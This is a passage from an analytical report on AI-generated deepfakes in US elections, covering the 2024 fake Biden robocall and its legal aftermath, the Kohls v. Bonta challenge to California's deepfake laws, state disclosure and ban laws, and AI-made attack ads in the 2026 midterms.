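Generative AI may also make campaigns less willing to back down. Cruz's staff lost almost nothing by withdrawing the fake handshake image, since a real photograph made the same point. A campaign whose clip shows a confession that never happened has no real footage to replace it with, so it would probably fight harder to keep the clip.

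The experiments on fact-checking all concern statements in words. If the Italian pattern also held for pictures, pressure would push campaigns away from forgeries that fact-checkers can rate false and towards material that campaigns can call parody, which fact-checkers can't rate false. This would benefit voters who might have believed the forgeries, but it would not make political advertising more truthful.

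The tagline result gives only indirect reason for caution about disclosure labels. "I approve this message" identifies who stands behind an advertisement, while an AI label discloses how it was made, and that information could just as easily lower trust as raise it.

Newhouse's rule, that a fact-check matters only when an opponent pays to spread it, is harder on candidates attacked with false pictures than on those attacked with false words. Obama could mock the welfare claim without running Romney's advertisement, but Harris had to hand out copies of the false handshake picture to denounce it.

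## The fake Biden robocall in New Hampshire, 2024

Steve Kramer, an American political consultant, wanted a fake recording of President Biden telling New Hampshire Democrats to skip their presidential primary. On the morning of Saturday 20 January 2024, three days before the vote, he emailed a script to an acquaintance in New Orleans, a street magician who knew how to use voice-cloning software. About 75 minutes later the magician sent back two versions in an imitation of Biden's voice, made on the Eleven Labs website. Kramer's father paid the magician $150. The Federal Communications Commission (FCC), which regulates American telephone networks, reported these details in its *Forfeiture Order* (2024), based on emails, subpoenas and an interview with Kramer.

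In the recording, the imitation Biden used one of the president's favourite words, "malarkey", and told listeners to "save your vote for the November election". It added, "Your vote makes a difference in November, not this Tuesday." In fact, voting in a primary does not affect anyone's right to vote in November.

The Democratic National Committee had moved New Hampshire's primary from its traditional early slot, but the state held it early anyway. Biden kept his name off the ballot, and supporters organised a write-in campaign. Kramer found the phone number of one of those supporters, a former chair of the state party, in a federal filing and had his calls display it, a practice called spoofing. This made the calls look local and friendly. On the Sunday evening, a firm named Voice Broadcasting placed 9,581 of them to people likely to vote Democratic.

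### How investigators found him

On Monday morning, as news of the calls spread, Kramer sent the magician a link to an article with the message "shhhhhhh". Kramer later told him, wrongly, that nobody could trace a spoofed call. Spoofing changes the number on the recipient's screen but not each phone company's records of whose calls it carried. An industry tracing group identified Lingo Telecom as the carrier that had put the calls onto the network. Lingo named its customer, Life Corporation, and Life named Voice Broadcasting, a firm under the same ownership. In a 7 February answer to an FCC subpoena, Life identified Kramer as the client.

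The public learned Kramer's name on 23 February, when the magician told NBC News about the job and said Kramer had asked him to delete their emails. Kramer accepted responsibility three days later.

### Was it a warning?

Kramer said he wanted to show the public how dangerous AI voices were and push regulators to act. He compared himself to a tester who slips through airport security to expose its flaws. "I believe in my actions and I did them deliberately," he told investigators, and he refused to apologise to the people who got the call. At his trial, he said AI calls in campaigns had worried him so much that he made a New Year's resolution to do something, which would be "my one good deed this year" (Insurance Journal, 2025).

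Some of the evidence supports him. He told investigators that he picked the former party chair's number because she had press contacts and he knew she "would blow it up", which suggests he wanted the calls to be noticed. He had done ballot-access work for Dean Phillips, who was running against Biden, but he said Phillips's campaign knew nothing about the calls. The FCC identified no other sponsor.

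Kramer's conduct before the magician spoke is harder to explain. A security tester reports a flaw at once, usually to the people who hired him. Kramer could have sent a second message to the same numbers on Monday, telling voters that the first was fake, but he kept quiet for five weeks and seems to have tried to remove the evidence. The former chair, who had answered calls from confused strangers on Sunday evening, spent Monday correcting the story herself. The evidence is consistent with Kramer wanting a scandal about AI without being named in it. If so, the call began as a covert deception and became open misuse only after he failed to keep his role secret.

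It is also unclear how many people the call kept at home, and no published estimate seems to exist. Kramer denied that it had suppressed turnout and, according to Fortune (2024), pointed to Biden's wide margin as a write-in candidate, but that margin doesn't show how many recipients stayed home.

### The ruling on AI voices

On 8 February 2024, eighteen days after the calls, the FCC confirmed that existing robocall law covers AI-generated voices. The Telephone Consumer Protection Act of 1991 restricts calls that use an "artificial or prerecorded voice" and requires the recipient's prior consent for most such calls to mobile phones. The FCC ruled that a cloned voice is artificial. Because the Act regulates consent rather than accuracy, it allows a caller who has permission to use a cloned voice and prohibits calls made without permission even if every word is accurate.

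Kramer claimed that without him the regulations "would have never changed". At most he sped up the change, since the FCC had opened the proceeding in 2023. His own call would probably have fallen under the Act without the ruling, because it played a recording. The ruling matters more for software that generates speech during a live conversation, where a caller might otherwise have argued that nothing was prerecorded.

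Inside Global Tech (2024) pointed out that the FCC also did not accuse Kramer or Lingo of breaking the robocall restrictions. It relied instead on the Truth in Caller ID Act of 2009, which forbids spoofing with intent to defraud or cause harm, and treated the cloned voice as evidence of that intent. Kramer would not have been fined under that law if he had made the same calls from his own number.

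### The $6 million fine

The FCC started from its usual $1,000 for each spoofed call, doubled it because the conduct was intentional, egregious and harmful, and multiplied by the 3,000 calls that its staff had individually checked:

$1,000 × 2 × 3,000 = $6,000,000

At the same rate, all 9,581 calls would have cost Kramer about $19.2 million. The FCC proposed the fine in May 2024. Kramer confirmed by email that he had received the notice but offered no defence, and in September the FCC imposed the full amount. According to Bloomberg Law's *FCC Levies $6 Million Fine Against Biden Robocaller* (2024), FCC chair Jessica Rosenworcel warned anyone who flooded phones with such material that "we will find you, and you will pay".

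The FCC found Kramer, but he has not paid. He was still refusing in December 2025, and in June 2026 the Supreme Court's decision in *FCC v. AT&T* made his refusal look legally safer. The Court held that such fines are not binding until the Justice Department sues and wins before a jury, which owes no deference to the FCC's findings. The Congressional Research Service's *FCC v. AT&T* (2026) explains that no interest builds up in the meantime and that refusing to pay carries no penalty. The Justice Department has five years from the date of an order to sue, so its deadline for Kramer is the end of September 2029. It does not appear to have sued by December 2026. In the decision rule set out earlier, L was $6 million, but q, the chance of having to pay it, was much smaller than the FCC's announcement suggested.

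### The companies that carried the calls

Carriers attach a digital signature to calls to show the receiving network how confident they are that the caller may use the displayed number. Lingo gave Kramer's calls the highest rating, as JD Supra noted, although the number belonged to someone who knew nothing about the calls. On 6 February 2024 the FCC ordered Lingo to stop putting illegal robocalls onto the network. It also told every other American carrier that they could lawfully refuse all of Lingo's traffic if it did not act within 48 hours. This threatened Lingo's business, because a phone company depends on other networks to connect its calls.

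The FCC later proposed fining Lingo $2 million, and Lingo settled in August for $1 million. It also agreed to check the identities of its customers and upstream suppliers more carefully and to follow the signature rules strictly. Its offence was vouching for the wrong number, and the FCC did not expect it to listen to the recording. A carrier that passes on a cloned voice from a correctly displayed number would therefore not be liable on the same ground.

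Lingo, the carrier, halved its penalty by negotiating with the FCC, while Kramer, the consultant, ignored the agency, received the full proposed fine and didn't pay it. In the AT&T case, the phone companies told the Supreme Court that no carrier wants to "thumb its nose at its principal regulator". Lingo needs the FCC's goodwill every day, but Kramer doesn't because he holds no licence from the agency.

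### The trial

New Hampshire prosecutors charged Kramer in May 2024 with voter suppression, a felony that carries three and a half to seven years in prison, and with impersonating a candidate, which carries up to one year. He faced decades in prison across 22 counts. He never denied arranging the calls, but a Belknap County jury acquitted him of all charges in June 2025 (Ramer, 2025, *New Hampshire jury acquits consultant behind AI robocalls mimicking Biden*).

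Juries give no reasons, so the grounds for Kramer's acquittal can only be inferred from the arguments. His main argument was that the primary was a meaningless straw poll, held in defiance of the national party, and that the state's voter suppression law therefore did not apply to it. But the state had run a real election, and the party eventually seated New Hampshire's delegates. The wording of the script may also have helped him. Prosecutors alleged that it implied primary voters would lose their vote in November, but the message never quite stated this. The script also did not include Biden's name, and Biden was not on the ballot. Or the jurors may have believed Kramer's claim that he meant to do good. None of these grounds would make it lawful in general to clone a president's voice to mislead voters, though an acquittal after an admission is unlikely to encourage other prosecutors.

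### The League of Women Voters' lawsuit

In March 2024 the League of Women Voters, a civic group that registers and informs voters, sued Kramer, Lingo, Life, and Voice Broadcasting in federal court. The other plaintiffs were its New Hampshire branch and three people who had received the call, recognised it as a fake and voted anyway. Lingo settled in March 2025. Both Life and Voice Broadcasting accepted a court judgment in May and acknowledged, according to the League, that the call "had the potential to intimidate voters".

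Kramer never appeared. When a defendant ignores a lawsuit, the court may treat the factual claims in the complaint as true, and a magistrate judge did so in October 2025. The U.S. District Court for the District of New Hampshire's *Report and Recommendation* (2025) found him liable under the Voting Rights Act, the Telephone Consumer Protection Act and two state election laws. His acquittal did not prevent this, because a civil claimant has to show only that a claim is more likely true than not. Each voter was entitled to $500 under the telephone law and $2,000 under state law, and the magistrate tripled the total to $7,500 because Kramer had acted knowingly. On 21 November the district judge ordered him to pay the three voters $22,500 in total and barred him from similar conduct nationwide.

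Kramer wrote in an email to a reporter, "I never responded to them because I was already acquitted on 22 counts." He called the suit a publicity stunt and said he would not pay. The plaintiffs' lawyers said they would consider further action. Unlike the FCC's fine, the award is already a binding court judgment, but the plaintiffs still have to collect it.

The result is a weaker precedent than the League suggested when it called it "critical", because nobody argued Kramer's side. Courts also disagree about whether private citizens can sue under the relevant part of the Voting Rights Act, and the magistrate assumed they could without deciding the point. An earlier ruling in the same case is more useful to future plaintiffs. In March 2025, after hearing argument from both sides, the court denied Life and Voice Broadcasting's motion to dismiss the claims and held that a message like this one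 could amount to an attempt to intimidate or coerce voters.

The ban may matter more than the money. The magistrate judge thought it necessary because Kramer was "likely, given his attitude," to do it again, and he would risk punishment for contempt if he broke the injunction. No later call has come to light, which may be because of the ban or because Kramer had no further use for a cloned voice once the first call had made his point.

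### Who else changed their behaviour

The clearest sign that the rules constrain anyone is that a political group asked for a waiver, which it would have had no reason to do if it meant to ignore them. In August 2026 the Club for Growth, a conservative organisation that campaigns on economic policy, asked the FCC to let political callers use artificial voices, including AI-generated ones, on mobile phones without prior consent. Its president, David McIntosh, argued that the Constitution protects a conversation with a voter at least as well as a message about a delivery, which callers may already send. The group also said that AI calls would let campaigns reach voters in more languages.

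Opponents replied that the change would invite deception just before the midterm elections. Tim Harper of the Center for Democracy and Technology called the existing rule a major deterrent for bad actors, according to ABC News' *FCC considers allowing more political robocalls before midterms* (2026). The FCC took public comments, but a spokesperson told Reuters it had "zero plans" to act, according to Token Runner's *Robocalls Before the Midterms* (2026). The consent rule was still in force a week before the vote.

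Harper's view is plausible, and no other robocall in a candidate's cloned voice has become nearly as notorious as Kramer's. But the rarity of such calls is poor evidence that the penalties deterred them. They were also rare before 2024, so there is no higher earlier rate to compare with. As with fact-checks, nobody knows how many there would have been without the threat of a penalty. Other causes may also have kept them rare, since campaigns were cautious about AI in 2024 for their own reasons and many states have since passed laws on election deepfakes.

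Heavy fines had not deterred Kramer himself. Two conservative activists, Jacob Wohl and Jack Burkman, had been fined about $5.1 million and criminally charged for robocalls in 2020 that tried to frighten voters in majority-black areas out of voting by mail. Kramer, who described himself as "knowledgeable about everything that's going on" in politics, sent out his own robocall less than four years after those calls.

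People who want to fake an opponent's words may also have found that video works better than the telephone. Dale Leal reported in *Political ads made with AI break into the midterms campaign* (2026) that researchers and journalists had identified more than 200 AI-made commercials in the 2026 campaign. A video needs no phone list or spoofed caller ID, and the consent rule does not apply to it. If campaigns switched for those reasons, the robocall penalties moved the deception to another medium without reducing it.

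Covert use of cloned voices has continued. In October 2026 the FBI warned that criminals were imitating candidates' voices to steal money and voters' personal data (Markovic, 2026, *Scammers clone candidates' voices to steal cash and voter data*). Like Kramer in January 2024, these callers expect nobody to find them. Kramer is the best-known offender and has not paid his fine, so it gives them little reason to stop.

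## The Harris parody video and California's deepfake laws

Christopher Kohls makes satirical political videos under the name Mr Reagan. On 26 July 2024, five days after President Biden withdrew from the presidential race, he published a mock campaign advertisement for Vice President Kamala Harris. The narrator, an AI clone of Harris's voice, calls herself a diversity hire and a "deep state puppet" and doubts that she knows how to run the country. Kohls put the word "parody" in the title. Elon Musk reposted the video on X, the social network he owns, without that word.

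Unlike Steve Kramer, Kohls hid nothing. His most prominent critic was Gavin Newsom, the Democratic governor of California, who wrote on X that the video "should be illegal". According to the Hamilton Lincoln Law Institute's *Kohls v. Bonta* (2024), a page by Kohls's lawyers, Musk cited an invented professor with a rude name to support his claim that parody is legal in America. On 17 September Newsom signed two bills on election deepfakes, AB 2839 and AB 2655, and announced that he had made the video illegal in his state. Musk then reposted the video, joking that it would be a shame if it went viral.

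Kohls sued minutes after the signing. X, the video platform Rumble, the satirical news site The Babylon Bee and the commentator Kelly Chang Rickert also sued, and the court combined the cases as *Kohls v. Bonta*, after Rob Bonta, the state's attorney general. On 2 October, 15 days after Newsom signed AB 2839, Judge John Mendez suspended most of it. In August 2025 he ruled against both laws.

### What the two laws required

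Both laws covered "materially deceptive" content, meaning digitally created or altered audio or video that a reasonable person would wrongly take for an authentic record. They mainly targeted content that falsely showed a candidate doing or saying something, in a way reasonably likely to harm the candidate's reputation or chances of election. The laws also covered some fakes about election officials.

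| | AB 2839 | AB 2655 |
|---|---|---|
| Whom it bound | Anyone who distributed or republished the content | Online platforms with at least a million Californian users in the past year |
| Main duty | Not to distribute the content in the 120 days before an election | To answer a user's report within 36 hours, and to remove or label the content within 72 |
| Who could sue | The government, or anyone who received the content | Candidates, officials, the attorney general and local prosecutors |
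| What they could win | Damages, legal fees and court orders | Court orders to remove or label the content |
| Ruling against it | Free speech and vagueness, 29 August 2025 | Conflict with federal law, 5 August 2025 |

AB 2839 exempted satire only if it carried a notice that the content had been manipulated for satire or parody. Kohls's lawyers say that the bill once exempted satire outright, and that legislators removed that exemption in coordination with Newsom's office.

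AB 2655 let candidates sue over a fake that a platform left up, but it gave nobody a claim over a joke or a genuine recording that a platform took down by mistake.

### Why the court struck down AB 2839

The First Amendment protects many deliberate lies. In *United States v. Alvarez* (2012), the Supreme Court struck down a federal law that made it a crime to lie about having received a military medal. States can still punish fraud and defamation, which involve injury to a specific person. In *Order Granting Plaintiffs’ Motion for Summary Judgment (AB 2839)* (2025), Mendez, of the US District Court for the Eastern District of California, found that AB 2839 went well beyond these exceptions. It covered fakes that were only likely to do harm, and it let people sue over fakes that had not injured them. Even the Electronic Privacy Information Center, which supported the state, conceded that the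 law was broader than existing rules against impersonation.

A law that singles out speech by its subject must pass strict scrutiny, which requires the state to have a compelling interest and to use the least restrictive means of serving it. Mendez accepted that California had a compelling interest in protecting elections from deepfakes, and cited the fake Biden robocall as one of the cases that had moved legislators to act. But he thought the state had less restrictive options. It could rely on existing claims such as defamation, allow only candidates harmed by a fake to sue, or ban only false statements about when, where and how to vote. It could also pay for public education, or leave correction to fact-checkers and other speakers.

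The law prohibited realistic fakes that damaged a candidate but not those that flattered one, although realistic flattery was almost as common as realistic attacks in the sample that Wack and colleagues studied. Candidates could publish deceptive content about themselves if they added a disclaimer, while most other people could not publish it at all.

The notice required on satire was so large that it would often have filled the screen, which Mendez concluded would "kill the joke". California asked him to strike down only the size rule. He refused because, with the general ban gone, the state would require labels on satire but not on malicious fakes.

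Finally, he found the law too vague. Someone who made a fake clip of a candidate promising open borders could not know in advance whether it would harm the candidate's chances, because it might please the candidate's supporters and alienate everyone else. At the hearing the state's lawyer would not say whether the law covered the Harris video, although Newsom had said publicly that it did.

Mendez's order protects only the named plaintiffs from enforcement of AB 2839. Two months earlier, in *Trump v. CASA*, the Supreme Court had ruled that federal judges generally may not issue injunctions that protect people outside the case. Other Californians can still cite Mendez's ruling if the state sues them.

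### Section 230 and the duties on platforms

A newspaper that prints a libellous letter is liable for it. Section 230 of the Communications Decency Act of 1996 exempts online services from this rule by barring courts from treating a "provider or user" of such a service as the publisher of information that somebody else supplied. The Act also overrides inconsistent state laws. Mendez ruled against AB 2655 only because it conflicted with the Act and, as Courthouse News reported, left the constitutional arguments aside.

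Neither side disputed that X and Rumble are online services or that users had supplied the videos. They disagreed about whether AB 2655 treated the platforms as publishers. Mendez held that it did, because deciding whether to remove material is a publisher's job, adding a label is similar to editing, and the reporting system existed only to prompt those decisions. He also relied on a separate part of Section 230 that protects services that give users tools for restricting objectionable material. Under AB 2655, a platform whose reporting tool did not satisfy the state would have faced a lawsuit.

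A state Senate committee had noted that the bill would probably face a challenge under Section 230, according to the *Answering Brief of Plaintiff-Appellee X Corp* (2026).

The brief also describes the practical burden. In the first half of 2024 X received about 224 million user reports on all subjects worldwide, or 1.2 million a day. For each reported election fake, a reviewer would have had to determine whether the candidate had really said the words and whether the clip was satire, which the law did not define. X also emphasised that the law would cover at least 866 candidates in the 2026 elections, but that figure includes 539 county and city clerks, who run elections and whom the law protects as officials, not as candidates. Still, even a state Assembly committee had warned that platforms would find such judgements much harder to make at scale than a court would case by case.

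California appealed in September 2025. Its lawyers argue that a platform with no choice about removing a fake is not exercising a publisher's judgement, and that any penalty would be for breaking state law, not for an editorial decision. They also argue that the law does not require platforms to search for fakes. X replied in March 2026 that Congress passed Section 230 to stop states from making these choices for platforms, and that if a duty to obey state law fell outside Section 230, nobody could use the section against any state law. X has an obvious interest in the outcome, but its second argument is hard to answer. The Ninth Circuit appeals court does not appear to have ruled by December 2026. In the meantime, California has agreed not to enforce AB 2655 against any service that Section 230 protects, which in practice means every large platform.

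Section 230 may also protect the people who repost fakes, because it covers users as well as providers. In 2006 the California Supreme Court applied it to a woman who had copied another person's article into online discussion groups. On that reading, Musk might have had a better defence against AB 2839 than Kohls, even though Kohls had labelled his video a parody and Musk's repost dropped the word.

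### How well the arguments hold up

Kohls and the other plaintiffs described their work as part of a long American tradition of ridiculing politicians. This makes them antipreneurs in Bloomfield's sense, defending an old practice against a new rule. Their case is strong on Kohls's intention, since a serious forger would be unlikely to make Harris call herself a puppet or put "parody" in the title. The law also favours them. In *Hustler Magazine v. Falwell* (1988), the Supreme Court refused damages to a television preacher over a crude mock advertisement because readers could not reasonably have taken it as fact.

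It is less clear that the Harris video fooled nobody. In court, each side argued the opposite of what its public statements implied. A speaker can challenge a law only if it might apply to them, and AB 2839 covered only content that looked authentic, so the satirists had to argue that videos like theirs could pass as real. California's lawyers argued that satire of this kind did not purport to be a genuine record and so fell outside the law, although Newsom had advertised the law as a ban on such videos. Mendez sided with the satirists, finding that ordinary people had mistaken their videos for real ones. By the test suggested earlier, the Harris video is satire because it works on a viewer who knows that every word is invented, but some viewers of Musk's copy probably did not know that.

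Newsom, a leading member of Harris's party, strengthened the free-speech argument by singling out one video attacking her, calling for a law against it, and then claiming to have signed one. Whatever the legislators intended, a later governor from either party could have used the same vague standards against critics.

The argument for counter-speech has less support than the ruling might suggest. California's expert testified that deepfakes stick in the memory and spread too fast for governments to counter. The satirists' expert testified that false posts on X can be corrected through Community Notes, which users write, and Grok, a chatbot made by Musk's own AI company. Mendez did not have to decide whether such corrections work, because the state had the burden of showing that they would fail, and he ruled that it had not. The fact-checks that Coppock and colleagues tested barely changed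 attitudes, and a video meant to ridicule can succeed even if nobody believes it. Newsom's condemnation was the most prominent counter-speech in this case, and it gave the video more publicity. Under the decision rule, R was probably negative for Kohls.

The legislators' best reply is that a correction or libel verdict that comes after the vote cannot change the result. Their main example, the robocall, went out two days before a primary. Mendez's suggested alternative, a ban on false statements about when and how to vote, might not have covered that call, because its script only implied the falsehood. However, existing federal and state laws did allow voters to sue Kramer.

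### Three bans and 28 disclosure laws

In June 2026 the National Conference of State Legislatures counted 31 states with election deepfake laws, according to Kansas Press Association's *As AI political deepfake advertisements go viral, state lawmakers struggle* (2026). Maryland, Minnesota and Texas ban certain election deepfakes even if they are labeled, and the other 28 states require disclosure. The Conference seems right to count Oregon among the 28, because Oregon's 2024 law requires candidates to disclose their use of AI in campaign advertisements, as Axios' *AI deepfakes test Oregon election law* (2026) explains. MultiState's *How States Are Regulating AI-Generated Election Content* counts Oregon's law as a ban, which would make the tally four bans and 27 disclosure laws. South Dakota's law, listed in WashU Law's *Political Media*, is titled "An Act to Prohibit the Use of a Deepfake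 to Influence an Election", but it allows deepfakes that carry a disclosure.

By August 2026, courts had permanently blocked the election deepfake laws of California and Hawaii, leaving 29 such state laws in force, according to Axios' *Voters face uneven AI deepfake protections* (2026). A separate California law still requires candidates and political committees to disclose when their advertisements use AI, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Judge blocks California law that targeted deepfake campaign ads* (2024).

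The 2019 Texas ban is a criminal law. It forbids making a deepfake video and publishing it within 30 days of an election in order to injure a candidate or influence the result, with a penalty of up to a year in jail and a $4,000 fine. It covers only video, so it doesn't apply to a cloned voice on the telephone, and it doesn't apply to videos published before the 30-day window. It also requires an intent to deceive, which gives a labelled parody a good defence.

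Minnesota's deepfake ban covers audio and images as well as video, and applies in the run-up to party conventions and during absentee voting. A candidate convicted under it can lose the nomination or the office. Kohls and Mary Franson, a state legislator, challenged the law in September 2024. In January 2025 a federal judge refused to suspend it, ruling that Franson had waited too long to sue and that Kohls had no standing, because no reasonable person would take his labelled parodies for genuine recordings. The judge also excluded a declaration submitted by the state from Jeff Hancock, a Stanford misinformation specialist, because it contained AI-generated citations to non-existent articles, for which Hancock apologised.

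X brought its own suit against Minnesota in April 2025. *Too Many Courts Are Letting States Take Wrecking Balls to the Internet* (Goldman, 2025) quotes a ruling, apparently from that case, in which the judge found that X's terms of service show no purpose of spreading deepfakes. The finding matters because Minnesota also punishes anyone who agrees to distribute a deepfake.

Maryland's ban applies year-round. It took effect on 1 June 2026 and requires the state's elections administrator to act on credible reports, according to Biometric Update's *Election deepfake laws spread across US ahead of 2026 midterms*. It restricts more speech than the Texas law and seems at least as open to a First Amendment challenge as AB 2839 was.

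Disclosure laws have been challenged too. Montana's Senate Bill 25 requires a notice on election communications that contain AI-made deepfakes. In 2026 a committee called Accountability in State Government sent mailers attacking three candidates. It had added pride flags and buttons to real photographs, according to Kiowa County Press' *Digitally altered political mailers spur lawsuit over Montana AI law*, and it accused the candidates of spending taxpayers' money on a "woke agenda". The candidates complained to the state regulator. The committee's treasurer, former legislator Dan Bartel, denied that the pictures were deepfakes, and the committee sued over the law.

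Janet Ellis, who sponsored the law, said in its defence, "It just requires disclosure" (KTVQ's *Montana law restricting AI-generated political content heard in federal court*). In August, just before a court hearing, the regulator concluded that the mailers were satire and said he would dismiss all three complaints, according to the committee's lawyers in Hamilton Lincoln Law Institute's *Montana Election Regulator Concedes HLLI Client’s AI Political Mailers Are Protected Satire* (2026). Calling them satire is a stretch, because a reader who knew that the committee had added the flags would still understand the insult but would no longer think that the candidate had posed with one. In September Judge Susan Watters nevertheless found the law likely unconstitutional (MediaPost's *Montana Deepfake Law Likely Unconstitutional, Judge Rules*, 2026). The law applied to negative advertisements, so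 it had the same one-sidedness that Mendez had criticised in California.

The remaining 19 states have no such law. Higginbotham (2026) reported in *No disclosure rules for AI ads in Kansas, Missouri* that campaigns ran AI-generated advertisements in the Kansas race for the U.S. Senate and in a Missouri House race, and that neither state required them to tell voters the ads were made with AI.

### The gap in federal law

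In 2023 the advocacy group Public Citizen asked the Federal Election Commission, which enforces campaign finance law, to write a rule on deepfakes. The Commission declined in September 2024 and instead issued an interpretation saying that the existing ban on "fraudulent misrepresentation" applies whatever technology a campaign uses.

That ban is narrow. It prohibits a candidate, or someone working for one, from falsely claiming to speak for another candidate or party in a damaging way. It would cover a campaign that sent out a forged message in its opponent's name. It probably does not cover an advertisement that shows a fake opponent saying something embarrassing but names its real sponsor. Super PACs mostly fall outside it because they are independent of candidates.

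Congress has not passed a comparable law. *The Federal and State Legislative Landscape* (Hooshidary and Kuckuk, 2024) lists the bills before Congress in 2023 and 2024. The most ambitious, the Protect Elections from Deceptive AI Act (S. 2770), would have banned deceptive AI-made media about federal candidates. A Senate committee approved it in May 2024, but the full Senate never voted on it, and its sponsors reintroduced it in 2025. The bill exempts satire without requiring a label and lets the depicted candidate sue, so it is closer than AB 2839 to what Mendez said a state could do. But it would still single out political speech by its content, so courts would probably apply strict scrutiny to it too. In June 2026, *AI Restrictions in Political Ads* (2026), by the law firm Wiley, still advised clients that federal law did not regulate such advertisements.

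### Penalties and labels in practice

No campaign appears to have been fined or convicted under a state election deepfake law by December 2026. The judgment against Kramer doesn't count because he made his calls before New Hampshire passed its deepfake law. The Montana complaints came closest, but a regulator backed down and a judge sided with the accused.

The lack of penalties has several possible explanations. Some campaigns may be complying. The bans in Texas and Minnesota apply for only part of the year, and regulators may not want to test a weak law in court. Many laws also cover only fakes that look real. The Spokesman-Review's *AI-generated content is flooding political campaigns* (2026) describes a July 2026 advertisement that showed Newsom operating a robotic party machine. It would not have broken AB 2839 even if the law had survived, because nobody would think the machine was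 real. Similar questions arise under Michigan's law about advertisements showing a threatening tractor and a fist fight between candidates, both described in *AI campaign ads are here. Is Michigan’s new deepfake law ready?* (Hermani, 2026).

It is also unclear whether advertisers disclose AI more often where the law requires it. Goldin (2026), in *AI ads are popular in the 2026 midterms*, reported for the Associated Press that state laws had not stopped campaigns from running AI advertisements without disclosure. Franz and Ridout (2026), in *We've tracked $80M of spending on almost 170 AI‑generated political ads*, also found many without disclosure, and blamed the patchwork of state laws. The laws may still have raised the rate of labelling, even though many advertisements remain unlabelled.

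Comparing states with and without disclosure rules would be difficult. A law may not apply to an advertisement that is obviously unreal or that appears too early in the campaign. Candidates for Congress can argue that federal election law overrides state rules on their advertising, and platforms have their own labelling policies. The best test would compare advertisements by the same sponsor in both kinds of state, but nobody seems to have published such a comparison.

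## The Schumer video and the AI attack ads of the 2026 midterms

On 17 October 2025, in the third week of a federal government shutdown, the National Republican Senatorial Committee (NRSC), the Senate Republicans' campaign arm, posted a 30-second video on X and YouTube. In it, an AI-made likeness of Chuck Schumer, the Democratic leader in the Senate, grins and repeats "Every day gets better for us". A narrator then says that the shutdown is making things worse across America and that Democrats love it. The committee did not hide its use of AI, and it defended the video the same day.

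### What was real and what the committee added

Schumer did say the sentence to Punchbowl News, a politics site, which published it on 9 October without audio or video, according to NPR's *A GOP attack ad deepfakes Chuck Schumer with AI* (2025). He went on to say that Democrats had expected the fight to be about health care and had prepared for it, while Republicans had expected Democrats to give in within a day or two. Read in full, the remark is a boast about tactics. Many voters would find it callous during a shutdown, and the committee had every right to quote it.

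The video left out the explanation and added a voice and a face. It makes Schumer sound as if he is gloating, while the printed interview leaves readers to guess at his tone. Associated Press (2025) noted that the video ends with an invented close-up of Schumer grinning widely and also contains genuine footage of military service members in line at a food bank.

The committee labelled the fake footage "AI GENERATED" in small, transparent type in the bottom right-hand corner, next to its logo, and YouTube added its own notice. Hany Farid, a Berkeley professor who studies manipulated media, told NPR that people scrolling through social media would probably not notice the corner text. He also argued that a campaign that only wanted to publicise the quotation could have printed it over a photograph of Schumer, as campaigns often do. His argument is hard to rebut, because a photograph with the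 quotation would have included everything that was true in the video.

Reporters at right-leaning outlets objected too. Jon Levine of the Washington Free Beacon acknowledged the label but wrote that "we are at the doorstep of a terrifying new world". Ramsey Touchberry of the Washington Examiner had not seen the committee fake a video of an opponent before and called it a slippery slope. Terman found criticism from one's own side most effective, but the committee does not depend on these reporters' approval as it does on that of donors or senators.

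### "Own words" and "here to stay"

Joanna Rodriguez, the committee's communications director, defended the video partly by saying that "these are Chuck Schumer's own words" and that it let voters "see and hear how proud he is of his shutdown". The words are his, but they come from a printed interview, so the committee created the pride that voters saw and heard.

A better version of this defence is that campaigns have always read out their opponents' words in sneering voices over gloomy music, which also adds a tone the speaker may not have used. Nobody thinks that is forgery, because viewers know the sneer is the narrator's. A realistic deepfake makes the opponent appear to sneer, and only viewers who notice the label can tell that the campaign added it.

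Rodriguez gave the second defence on X, where she wrote that "AI is here and not going anywhere" and told critics to "adapt & win or pearl clutch & lose". This argument would justify any use of the technology, including a wholly invented confession, and it doesn't address whether the video was misleading. She was more modest with the Associated Press, saying that the use of AI in campaigns would be "up to legal and ethical parameters".

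Defending the video as accurate implies accepting a standard for such videos, but telling critics to adapt or lose does not. The committee's later videos would show which attitude was closer to its own.

Whether the Schumer video helped Republicans is unknown. In The Bulwark's *How to Counter the GOP's AI Psyops*, the Democratic strategist Max Flugrath cites an NBC News poll from a week later, in which 52 per cent of voters blamed President Trump and congressional Republicans for the shutdown and 42 per cent blamed Democrats. This is weak evidence that the video failed, because one online clip would hardly move a national poll and Flugrath gives no earlier figure for comparison.

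### Ossoff, Healey and a video that Cuomo deleted

Other campaigns soon made similar videos. In Georgia, the campaign of Mike Collins, a Republican congressman running for the Senate seat held by the Democrat Jon Ossoff, posted a video in which a fake Ossoff says that he voted to keep the government closed and has only ever seen a farm on Instagram. Collins's campaign could not use the defence offered for the Schumer video, since Ossoff had said no such thing. It instead presented itself as a pioneer of new tactics that reach voters without going through the press. According to The Bulwark, it also altered a photograph of a rally to make Ossoff's supporters look like gang members. Ossoff's campaign pledged not to use misleading deepfakes. In Massachusetts, Brian Shortsleeve, who was seeking the Republican nomination for governor, used an AI imitation of the Democratic incumbent, Maura Healey.

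Andrew Cuomo's campaign for mayor of New York backed down over an AI-made advertisement called "Criminals for Zohran Mamdani", which it posted a few days after the Schumer video. In it, invented criminals, including a black man in a keffiyeh who robs a shop, endorse Mamdani, Cuomo's opponent. The campaign soon deleted the advertisement and said that a junior employee had posted an unfinished draft by mistake.

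Cuomo had more to lose than the NRSC. He was a former Democrat running as an independent in a heavily Democratic city, and he needed votes from people who found the video racist. The video also offended people more for its racial stereotype, which broke a much older norm, than for its use of AI. Cuomo openly used AI in another advertisement, which shows him working as a subway conductor, a stockbroker and a window washer, according to Axios' *An explosion of AI deepfakes is redefining American elections*. By blaming a junior employee, his campaign conceded that it should not have published the video, which neither the NRSC nor Collins conceded about theirs.

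Cuomo lost little by deleting the video. It had been online only briefly, and he had other ways to call Mamdani soft on crime. Opponents had saved copies and kept circulating them, so it remained in view. Somebody in the campaign, rather than the public reaction, may have prompted the deletion. Even so, the deletion fits the critics' expectation better than anything else in the 2025 and 2026 campaigns.

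### The March 2026 video of James Talarico

James Talarico, a Texas state legislator and former teacher, won the Democratic nomination for the US Senate in March 2026. Within days the NRSC released an 85-second video in which a fake Talarico speaks into the camera for more than a minute. The likeness reads real tweets from 2021 about transgender issues, race and religion, and one from 2013 in which he recalled attending a Planned Parenthood event as a teenager. A narrator calls it a "dramatic reading".

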